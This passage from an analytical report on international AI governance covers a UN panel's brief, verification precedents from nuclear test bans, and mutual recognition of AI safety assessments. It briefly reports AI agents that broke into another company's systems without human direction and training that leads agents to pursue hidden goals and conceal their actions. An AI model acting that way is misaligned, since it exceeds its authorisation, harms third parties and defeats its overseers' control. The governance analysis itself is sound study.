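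The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's finding of failures in network isolation, the handling of login credentials, monitoring and response. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they are doing. In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, and made no recommendations.

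The panel produced its assessment two months after the disclosure, which is very fast for an international panel. But Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this brief as an "advance unedited version".

### Whether governments accept the experts as impartial

The United States voted against appointing the panel, although two of the members are American. It objected to the UN's role before the panel had found anything, so the vote does not show that Washington thinks the members are biased. China's vote in favour reveals just as little about its view of the members, because supporting a panel without powers commits China to almost nothing. A better test would be whether a government accepts a finding it dislikes, but the panel is too new to have much of a record.

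Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel named its donors but did not disclose how much they gave, on what conditions, or how much of the support was in kind. It also published no declarations of its members' interests. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

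The panel has safeguards that partly address this concern. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. Tucker and colleagues say the gaps are not evidence of capture, but a suspicious government cannot read the members' declarations and so cannot check them. The panel's first brief concerned OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, although Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by its own models. The scale of the OpenAI incident is a good reason for choosing it, and there is no evidence that a donor had any influence. The panel could address such suspicions much more easily if it published its members' interests and its reasons for choosing subjects.

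Other bodies show that this is practical. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' interests. At the IPCC, experts disclose their interests confidentially and a standing committee reviews them. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy only in 2011, after an outside review. The critics also have ties, since Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received Omidyar money. The article discloses both ties at the end, which is roughly what the critics ask of the panel.

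No nationality may have more than two members on the UN panel, so the United States and China together have four of the 40, although institutions in those two countries produced 88% of the notable models of 2025. A panel chosen only for knowledge of frontier models would have a very different membership. But it would probably know less about problems such as the preliminary report's example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. It would also give most governments less reason to accept its findings.

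Nationality is only a rough guide to where people work. Barral, the panel's only French member, works for an American-owned company, and Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. These members bring knowledge that academics may lack, but they also have an obvious conflict of interest. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed allowing no more than three experts with industry ties in each working group. Its summary, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended that the main committee have no members with direct ties to industry or government. That seems a sensible compromise, because people from industry could explain how models work without voting on the conclusions.

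Even members with no ties to industry depend on companies for much of their evidence. The panel warned that developers largely design their own safety tests, yet Tucker and colleagues object that the panel's own claims about capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, traces the report's claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model to two Anthropic pages and a post by one of its partners. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model in April, so the panel could have used independent evidence. For its September brief, the panel relied on disclosures by both companies but also on an investigation by METR. This is better, but because the panel cannot demand evidence, it will always find it easier to study companies that disclose their accidents than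 companies that hide them.

Some critics think the panel's claim to neutrality is misleading. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, even though the panel elsewhere calls design and deployment decisions the main drivers of harm. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, adds that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is partly political. These critics are right that no panel can choose its questions by science alone, but governments can accept an answer as sound without agreeing that the question was the most important one.

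Consensus can also make findings too cautious. In 2007 the IPCC projected sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out possible rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets because scientists could not agree on how to estimate them. Its 2013 report included some of these changes, and the top of the range rose to 82 centimetres. Coastal planners who relied only on the 2007 figures could have built sea walls too low.

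A cautious finding is harder to reject. The UN panel includes citizens of the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, and a sceptical government has much better reason to believe a statement they all support than a bolder one from a single country's institute. But readers cannot tell which statements have that support, because the panel reports "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Neither the Chinese nor the US government can know, for example, whether the Chinese members agreed with a particular warning.

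Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish disagreements and state its confidence in each finding. Suppose 30 members think a certain disaster has a 2% chance of happening and ten think it has a 30% chance. A government would learn almost nothing from a report that said only that experts disagree. The average estimate is 9%, but the government would also benefit from knowing that a quarter of the panel is seriously alarmed, and why.

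In its September brief, the panel said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Governments with AI companies to protect would probably not have accepted that sentence if they had been approving the text line by line. The panel's independence from governments let it say this quickly and plainly, but it also means that no government approved the text or has to defend it.

### How seismologists prepared for a nuclear test ban

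Scientists sent by rival governments can also develop the tools for an agreement before there is one. Nuclear testing is the best example. The 1963 test ban treaty left underground explosions legal, largely because the two sides could not agree on how to tell them from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

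Seismology offered a way to reduce the number of inspections needed. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, whereas an earthquake is usually a slip along a fault, so they produce different mixtures of seismic waves. Distant stations can record both, and differences in the waves' arrival times show where they came from. But this requires many stations, including some in countries that distrust each other, to measure in the same way and share their data quickly.

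In 1976 the multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, on a Swedish proposal, to design a network for exchanging seismic data that could help verify a nuclear test ban. Governments chose the group's members but did not let them decide whether a test ban was desirable or whether a particular tremor had been a bomb. Each government would interpret the shared data for itself. The Soviet Union could therefore help build the network without giving foreigners the right to accuse it of cheating.

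The experts then tested their designs. In 1984, 37 countries spent two months exchanging basic measurements, such as wave arrival times. In a six-week exercise in 1991, stations also sent recordings of the waves to experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. A third trial began in January 1995 and ran continuously, with a prototype international data centre in Virginia. The experts learned from each exercise which stations, communication links and procedures did not work, at a time when no treaty depended on them.

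When governments began to negotiate a comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1994, they had a working system to build on. The end of the Cold War, not the group's work, had revived the idea of a ban after talks among the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1980. Governments finished the treaty in 1996, with a planned network of 170 seismic stations, plus other sensors. The treaty has not entered into force, but the network works well enough that more than 20 of its stations detected North Korea's first test in 2006, an explosion of less than a kiloton.

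An earlier attempt went much worse. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts took less than two months to agree on a network of up to 170 land-based posts to detect nuclear tests. Within months, American scientists had new data suggesting that small underground explosions were harder to detect than the experts had assumed, and the Soviet Union suspected that the United States was looking for an excuse. A standing group that runs regular trials can handle unwelcome findings better, because both sides see the data as it arrives.

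For AI, governments could give engineers a similarly narrow job, such as agreeing how to measure the computing power used in a training run, and let them hold exercises on old models. They could keep the group from judging who had broken a rule. But AI lacks some of the advantages that seismology had. Earthquake stations were already useful to everyone and gave away few military secrets, and rock does not change its behaviour to avoid detection. Twenty years is also far too long to wait. The seismologists held their first exercise eight years after their group began, and an AI group would need to hold one within its first year or so.

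### Unofficial dialogues

Scientists sometimes work in other countries without being sent by their governments. In July 1986 American seismologists set up stations near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, under an agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests at the time, so the instruments recorded earthquakes and background noise. These recordings still provided evidence on how well the region's hard rock carries the high-frequency waves that help reveal small explosions. The project also showed that the Soviet government would tolerate American monitoring equipment near one of its most secret sites, which many people in Washington had doubted.

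The closest equivalent in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its conveners include Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The participants met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025, and issued a joint statement each time. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, also worked with the researchers who wrote the paper on verification methods that the US and Chinese governments might accept.

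In the Oxford statement, participants asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing, participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, deceive its developers about its abilities, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks without human direction. In Venice, they called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai for red lines that outsiders could verify.

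It is hard to show that any of this has changed a government's policy. Two months after the Beijing meeting, companies at the Seoul summit agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which closely resemble red lines. But Anthropic had already published a policy with such thresholds in September 2023, before the dialogues began. In June 2024 Xi Jinping wrote to Yao praising his teaching and research, and a month later the Chinese Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. This suggests that senior officials pay attention to Yao, but many other people were giving them similar advice.

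In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives and interviews to trace how scientists who met foreign colleagues carried arms control ideas to Soviet leaders. Researchers may eventually find similar evidence about the AI dialogues, but the records will probably stay closed for decades. The current lack of proof therefore does not mean that the dialogues have failed.

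The participants' agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears. People who fear AI are more likely to accept an invitation to a meeting about its dangers. Bengio convenes the dialogues, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. The UN's *Panel Members* also lists him as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI. His roles are public, and some overlap is inevitable in a small field. These roles also help ideas move from private meetings into official reports. But a government that already doubts Bengio's judgement will not treat similar warnings from the dialogues, the report and the panel as independent confirmation.

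The red lines can also be hard to apply. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without a human directing each step. Whether this crossed the line on cyberattacks depends on how much harm counts as serious, and the scientists who drew the line had not said who would decide. A future dialogue could ask Chinese and Western participants to classify the incident separately and then compare their answers. If they disagreed about a case this well documented, governments would learn that the rule was not yet clear enough to put in a treaty.

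## Whether one country's assessment can count in another

Scientists can agree on how to test a model without their governments agreeing to accept each other's results. If state A's institute has spent two months examining the hospital model, state B may not want to repeat the work, and the developer will not want to go through it again in twenty countries. But B's regulator is responsible for the safety of B's patients, so it needs a good reason to rely on assessors it did not appoint, who work under another country's law.

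### Four ways to deal with different rules

Under harmonisation, A and B adopt the same rule, such as a limit on how often a model may leave a serious allergy out of a patient summary. Under equivalence, their rules differ, but B decides that A's rules give patients the same protection. B can make that decision alone, for one product at a time, without A doing the same for B.

Under a mutual recognition agreement, each jurisdiction accepts assessments made under the other's system. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, distinguish two forms and found only two examples of the more ambitious one, the European Union's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. In this form, countries recognise each other's rules, so anything a company can legally sell in one country it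 can also sell in the other. Even Australia and New Zealand exempt some products, including medicines, road vehicles and gaming machines.

In the narrower form, B keeps its own rules and accepts only that certain assessors in A are competent to test against them. An assessor in A would test the hospital model against B's limit on missed allergies, and B's hospitals could then buy it without another test. More than 130 of these agreements existed by 2016, most often for telecoms equipment, electronics and the inspection of medicine factories.

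Interoperability is the loosest of the four terms, and *Interoperability in AI Governance* (Onikepe, 2024) found no agreed definition of it. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for methods that help jurisdictions interpret and carry out cross-border AI safety governance in a common way, and describes its legal side as a "third way" between fragmentation and harmonisation. In practice, B's officials could read A's test report and compare it with their own, but would be free to reach a different verdict.

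At a UN meeting in July 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys described a failed attempt to match different countries' AI rules automatically. Both the EU's AI Act and a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) call for "transparency". But according to Ahmed, the ISO standard requires a model to be explainable, while the Act requires a company to be able to produce evidence such as system logs, so a company could meet one requirement and fail the other.

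### How a certificate crosses a border

A certificate issued in country A is useful in country B only if four conditions are met. The two countries must share a standard, so that both know what the certificate means. A competent assessor must test the product against that standard. An accreditation body must have examined the assessor, for example by checking its staff and records and watching it work, and formally found it competent. Finally, B needs a reason to trust A's accreditation body, usually an agreement between accreditors. Under the main agreements, accreditors from different countries inspect one another every few years.

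World trade rules support this system. ILAC's *The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade recognises the ILAC MRA*, a notice from an international association of accreditors, notes that the trade agreement names accreditation as a way to show that a foreign assessor is competent. Governments must accept foreign results whenever possible, but only if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives as much assurance as their own, so the decision stays with B. The agreement's preamble, in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, says that no country should be prevented from protecting its essential security, and governments could easily invoke this for a model that can break into hardened networks. The agreement covers goods, so it may not apply to a model that customers use over the internet.

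Accreditors' agreements do not bind governments either. Country B's health ministry may have no legal power to accept a laboratory's report, even if the laboratory is fully accredited.

The system already works for one kind of AI certificate. In January 2025 Anthropic obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, from an auditor that an American accreditation body had approved. A hospital in B can trust that certificate about as much as one from an auditor in its own country. But the standard covers the company's management procedures. It doesn't limit how many allergies an AI system may miss, and no comparable international standard specifies how safe a frontier model must be.

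Multilateral agreements save a great deal of negotiation. Twenty countries would need 190 bilateral agreements to recognise one another's assessors, but only one if they all joined the same arrangement.

### One model in the EU, the United States and China

Suppose an American developer releases the hospital model in all three places, both as a public chatbot and as software for doctors. The example is partly hypothetical because the leading American developers do not offer their chatbots in mainland China.

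| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess the model? | The developer, though the AI Office can run its own tests | Nobody under federal law, though the government asks for early access | The developer, or an assessor it hires |
| Against what? | The AI Act's duties on systemic risk | Criteria that the government has not published | A national standard with fixed pass marks |
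| Who sees the result? | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | The government and the developer | The internet regulator; the public sees only that the service is registered |

In the EU, the developer of a model that poses systemic risk must evaluate it and test it against attacks. The Act does not require an outside assessor for the model, although companies that sign the code of practice accept outside evaluation with some exceptions. But software like the doctors', which helps to choose treatments, usually counts as a medical device and needs a certificate from a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has approved.

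Article 39 of the AI Act also allows a body in another country to do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent level of compliance. This could eventually help a company that sells high-risk AI products in Europe. It wouldn't help with the general-purpose model underlying a product, because the Act doesn't require an outside body to certify the model.

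Under a US executive order, developers can voluntarily let the government preview a new model starting up to 30 days before release. The order says it is not intended to license models. But export restrictions in June 2026 forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June to 1 July, and an October analysis in Lawfare, an American legal publication, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Foreign regulators could reuse very little of the US government's work because it published no test results or pass mark. If B's hospitals had relied on one of these models, they would have lost access to it even if B had approved it.

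In China, before launching a public generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a provider must carry out a safety assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The national standard lists 31 risks, from discrimination to content that violates "core socialist values". The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. These rules would cover the chatbot, but probably not software that a hospital uses only internally, which might instead need approval as a medical device.

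### Which evidence could be reused

All three authorities could use many of the same test methods. A task that measures whether a model can break into a network works the same way in Brussels, Washington and Beijing. If testers recorded the model's exact version, settings and tools, they could also share the raw transcripts of what the model did. Each authority could then apply its own threshold without repeating the test.

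Some raw results would be too dangerous to share, such as a transcript in which the model explains how to make a pathogen more infectious. Others would apply to only one country's version of the model. If a developer added filters to pass the Chinese assessment, European tests of the safeguards would not show how the Chinese version behaves. Tests of the underlying model's abilities would still be useful.

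The legal judgement does not transfer, because officials in each jurisdiction apply a different test. European officials decide whether a developer has adequately reduced systemic risks, American officials decide whether a release threatens national security, and Chinese officials decide whether a service meets the national standard. The same transcripts could reasonably lead to three different decisions.

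On politically sensitive topics, assessors in different countries can score the same behaviour in opposite ways. If a model refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, a Chinese assessor may count the refusal as a success and an American one as censorship. In September 2025 the American testing centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre treated this as a defect, but a model that contradicted those narratives could have trouble passing the Chinese assessment. An agreement between the two countries would have to leave such tests out.

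Honest assessors would also sometimes disagree by chance. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 91% of all possible questions, and the pass mark is 90% on a random sample of 1,000. The model would fail about one time in eight, so two laboratories using separate samples would reach different verdicts more than a fifth of the time, even if neither made a mistake. A recognition agreement needs a rule for borderline cases, or developers will keep trying laboratories until one passes their model.

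### Joint tests by the safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025 to find out how closely its members' results agree. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the testing of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They measured its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages and whether it invented things when answering from a given text. Small differences in method, and in how the testers had tuned the model's performance, could change the scores.

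For the second, led by Singapore, the participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Both an AI grader and human reviewers judged the answers. The effectiveness of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader both varied by language. The participants also concluded that translations have to fit the local culture. A word-for-word translation of an American tax scam, for example, may not resemble anything a fraudster in Kenya would write, so a model's refusal to help with it is weak evidence that the model is safe there.

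The third test covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The participants concentrated on how to run such tests and did not try to rank the models. Agents are especially hard to test consistently because a small difference early in a task can make two runs diverge, and the results depend on the tools and budget the agent gets.

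These exercises make mutual recognition look feasible for some measurements. If institutes had accepted one another's scores in 2024, they would have been comparing figures that partly reflected each institute's test settings. They now know some of the causes of these differences and have agreed guidance on them. But the first two tests used models that anyone could download, so no institute had to share secrets about an unreleased product. No company's right to sell a model depended on the results, and governments may be much less willing to accept small differences when that right is at stake. China did not take part, so the tests don't show whether Chinese and Western assessors could agree.

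### How many independent assessments there are to recognise

Governments can recognise one another's assessments only if those assessments exist. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of 19 countries and the European Union in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They count none of these jurisdictions as home to a frontier AI developer. They found 136 provisions on evaluating AI in 16 of the jurisdictions. Ninety provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either.

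Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law, apply to the company that built the model. These two laws cover different models. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, while South Korea sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> and adds two further conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would normally have to meet the European duties but would fall outside the Korean category.

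Most of the provisions name a type of test without saying what counts as passing. If there is no pass mark, country B can accept country A's measurements but has no verdict to recognise. Safety testing is the most common type, with 21 provisions, but only two provisions call for tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is the most useful thing to know about a possible weapons risk.

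Counting provisions can make a country look more or less serious than it is. Japan has no binding AI rules in this dataset, yet an expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The count also gives a minor guideline the same weight as a major law. Still, the shortage of outside assessment is too large to result from the counting method.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, found that 14 of the 24 countries it examined, which included the United States and China, had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies, aligning standards and sharing test protocols. At most seven (fewer than 30%) had such arrangements for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. The researchers relied on public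 documents up to the end of August, and they warn that failing to find an arrangement does not prove that none exists.

The second figure is also hard to interpret because it combines several things. A country could score badly because it has never helped with a foreign investigation, even if its accreditation system is excellent. The study's recommended order of steps is more useful. Countries would first exchange methods and run joint evaluations, and only then "gradually explore" recognising each other's results. The experience of Europe and the United States suggests that this caution is sensible.

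### The EU-US agreement

In 1998, after four years of negotiation, the European Community and the United States signed an *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* covering six areas: telecoms equipment, electromagnetic interference, electrical safety, leisure boats, medicine factories and medical devices. According to its preamble, recognition must offer assurance "equivalent to the assurance offered by the Party's own procedures". The two sides allowed 18 months to three years, depending on the area, to build confidence in each other's assessors.

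By 2003 only the annexes on telecoms, electromagnetic interference and boats were working. The boat annex lapsed in 2006, after the EU added rules on noise and emissions that the annex did not cover. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that by 2016 the two remaining annexes covered only about a fifth of the trade the negotiators had expected.

The electrical safety annex failed because an independent regulator did not trust the assessors that trade negotiators had promised it would accept. The EU put forward laboratories from 15 countries, with applications largely in languages other than English. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace safety regulator, rejected several applications as incomplete and insisted on visiting the laboratories itself. The annex had left those visits to European authorities, so the European Commission thought the Americans were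 breaking the agreement.

Medical devices are the closest parallel to the hospital model, but the annex covering them never worked. European manufacturers could themselves declare that their low-risk devices met the rules, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) certified such devices itself. The two sides extended the three-year trial by two years and then gave up, though their regulators continued to cooperate informally.

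The annex on medicine factories also failed at first, but the two sides later revived it. It entered into force in November 2017, according to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. The FDA overcame its doubts by assessing the inspectorates of all 28 member states over five years and sending staff to watch each one inspect a factory, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality through EU Partnership*. The annex became fully operational for certain human medicines on 11 July 2019, as Belgium's medicines agency, FAMHP, announced in *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections* (2019). That was 21 years after the original signature. The two sides added veterinary medicines in 2023.

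The FDA still accepts only factory inspections from European regulators and decides for itself whether Americans may buy a medicine. Under a similar AI agreement, B could accept A's tests but make its own decision about its hospitals. This would partly answer an objection that consumer groups on both sides of the Atlantic raised in TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001). They argued that recognition can hand a government's duties to foreign regulators or private companies, and that European regulators had conceded it should never apply to product approvals.

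The consumer groups also warned that these agreements can make it harder to improve the rules, because each side has tied its procedures to the other's. This is a serious problem for AI, where a benchmark can go out of date within months. Governments would do better to recognise competent assessors and agree how to update the tests than to write particular benchmarks into a treaty.

Countries can recognise each other's assessments much more easily when their rules already match. In 2004 the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's approvals for 49 types of marine equipment, which was relatively simple because both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization. For AI, countries will probably have to do some work on common standards first.

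### How aviation audits governments

No country could inspect every foreign aircraft from scratch. The 1944 Chicago Convention, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), requires states to recognise one another's certificates for aircraft and crews if the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. But for decades nobody systematically checked whether states applied those standards.

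The United States began assessing foreign aviation authorities in the early 1990s and restricted airlines from countries that fell short. ICAO then started a voluntary programme, which became mandatory for all member states in 1999. Its auditors examine governments rather than airlines, checking whether each state has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors, a working system for issuing licences and a record of getting safety problems fixed. ICAO publishes scores, so other governments can see where a state is weak.

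In Thailand, for example, ICAO's auditors found serious problems in early 2015, particularly in how the authorities certified airlines. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai airlines. In June ICAO publicly listed the problem as a significant safety concern, and in December the United States downgraded Thailand's rating. Thailand reorganised its aviation authority and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO removed the warning in October 2017. The United States did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

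A similar audit for AI would help B judge whether A's authorities oversee developers properly, something no test of a model can show. Many countries would do badly. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven of their twenty jurisdictions, but only the European AI Office could act on what it found. An auditor would also need minimum standards to measure against. ICAO has thousands of them, built up since the 1940s, but governments have not agreed on any comparable set for AI.

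Auditing the authority does not guarantee that each of its certificates is sound. The American aviation regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing's employees. Other countries largely relied on the judgement of the regulator, which was one of the most respected in the world. Faulty flight-control software then contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and European regulators carried out their own review before letting it fly again.

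Supporters of recognition tend to overlook that a second assessment can catch what the first one missed. In the worked example, 90% of compliant countries and 30% of non-compliant ones would get a clean result from one assessment. If two assessors were fully independent, 81% of compliant countries and 9% of non-compliant ones would pass both. Two clean results would raise a belief of 0.5 that a country is compliant to 0.90, while one would raise it to 0.75. If B accepts A's result without doing any testing of its own, it gives up that extra confidence.

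B would lose less by skipping its own assessment if both assessors used the same benchmarks and so missed the same faults. B could also recover some of the benefit of a second assessment with little effort by repeating a random sample of A's tests, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. One competent test is probably enough for a telecoms handset, but B should want a second for an agent that will help to run the power grid.

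### Countries without laboratories

A mutual recognition agreement can work almost entirely in one direction. If country A has ten accredited AI laboratories and country B has none, B will accept A's certificates but have none of its own for A to accept. Developers will also have less reason to pay for tests in B, so B may never build a laboratory. In the UN discussion, Costa Rica's co-chair objected that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence." She argued that the countries with the most computing power have more say over which risks testers measure, which languages they use and whose certificates others accept.

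Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief for the nonprofit Partnership on AI based partly on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America, gives an example of what foreign tests can miss. A widely used test for social bias covers race, religion, gender and several other categories, but not caste. Before Indian researchers could begin testing, they had to remove unsuitable questions, write new ones, have people check them for relevance, translate them into seven languages and develop new measures. An Indian hospital could not have learned from a certificate based on the original test whether the model treated patients differently by caste.

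Dias also reports that only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI, and that access to closed models can cost testers thousands of dollars. Many interviewees saw the lack of computing power as a major obstacle. A country without enough computing power cannot study the internals of a large open-weight model on its own machines.

For testing a finished product, though, people may be scarcer than chips. Suppose B wants to check 30,000 patient summaries in each of five languages. If each summary costs three cents to produce, the computing bill is $4,500. If a doctor needs five minutes to check each one, the work takes 12,500 hours, or about seven years for one full-time doctor. B could use an AI grader and have doctors check a sample, but it would first have to show that the grader works in all five languages. The second joint test suggests that B cannot assume this.

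The objection is therefore strongest against accepting all foreign certificates. Refusing them all would leave a poor country worse off, since it would have to repeat expensive cyber and biological tests, whose results are much the same everywhere, or go without them. B could accept A's results on those dangers and have its own doctors and linguists assess what only they can judge.

Several proposals would help more countries to do this. Dias recommends that developing countries pool resources with one another as well as with richer countries. For example, neighbours that share a language could write one set of medical test questions together. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* (2026) proposes a federated network of AI institutes in which regional groups develop local expertise and contribute to common standards, because governance otherwise risks becoming "an exported product".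 The World Internet Conference study calls for low-cost public tools and materials in local languages, with long-term technical support. A donated testing platform may be useless within a year without that support.

Costa Rica suggested starting with "minimal viable interoperability". Before the next UN dialogue in 2027, governments would work on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents and ways to test models in many languages, while preparing to recognise one another's tests and audits. The list is realistic because most of it needs no treaty and little computing power, but it would not give another country's testers access to an unreleased model.

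B could get some of that benefit by supplying tests to an institute that does have access. B's doctors would write a confidential set of cases in their own languages, the institute would run them on the new model before release, and B would grade the transcripts itself. Kenya's part in the joint tests shows that countries without a frontier developer can contribute to such testing. B would still depend on the institute's access, which another government can interrupt, as Britain has found, but its hospitals could learn how the product performs in their languages before it goes on sale.

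## Whether governments act on what they learn

The last of the eight premises is that governments act on what they learn. Suppose tests show that the hospital model often gives unsafe advice in one of state B's languages. B's health ministry could suspend the model, restrict its use or demand a fix. It could also do nothing, because its hospitals have come to depend on the model and no other supplier offers one as good.

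Evidence also loses its power to deter if governments often fail to act on it. In the earlier example of inspections, racing in secret was worth 4 if undetected and keeping the agreement was worth 3, so inspectors deterred cheating if they caught more than 25% of secret races, assuming the other country always responded. If it responds to only a fraction *r* of the races it detects, then *d* × *r* must be above 25%, where *d* is the fraction of secret races detected. Inspectors who catch 40% of secret races then deter cheating only if the other country responds to more than 62.5% of the races they catch. If an undetected race is worth 10 instead of 4, *d* × *r* must be above 70%, so a country that responds to half of the races it detects could not deter cheating even if its inspectors caught every one.

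### Two theories of compliance

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep the treaties they sign. Before a government signs, officials from many agencies argue over what the country can accept, so the treaty usually serves its interests to some extent. Once the treaty is in force, following it becomes routine, and an official who wants to break it has to persuade the others. Chayes and Chayes think nobody could prove this tendency. They ask, for example, how a researcher would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They adopt the assumption because it helps people who are trying to improve compliance.

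Chayes and Chayes argue that most governments that break a treaty have not made a calculated decision to do so. The treaty's wording may be ambiguous, the government may lack staff or money, or social and economic conditions may have changed. They recommend settling disputes about meaning, giving technical and financial help, and making each state's conduct easier to see. They expect little from sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

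In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that governments generally comply with treaties. But they argue that governments choose which treaties to sign, and that most treaties ask for little more than governments would have done anyway. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier music.

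They define a treaty's depth of cooperation as the extent to which it changes what states would otherwise have done. In their main example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if each country would punish a breach by withdrawing cooperation for two periods. Deeper cuts require longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. Even if any breach ended cooperation permanently, no cut of more than about 37% would last.

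Most promises on AI are shallow, meaning that they require little change in behavior. A developer that already tests its models gives up little by promising to test them. The fact that a dozen companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that anyone would obey a ban on large training runs. Compliance also does not guarantee a good outcome. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention fully complied with its quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed.

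The explanations Chayes and Chayes offer also fail in some cases. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution was clearly worded and gave governments enough time to comply, and governments with more political capacity did not comply better.

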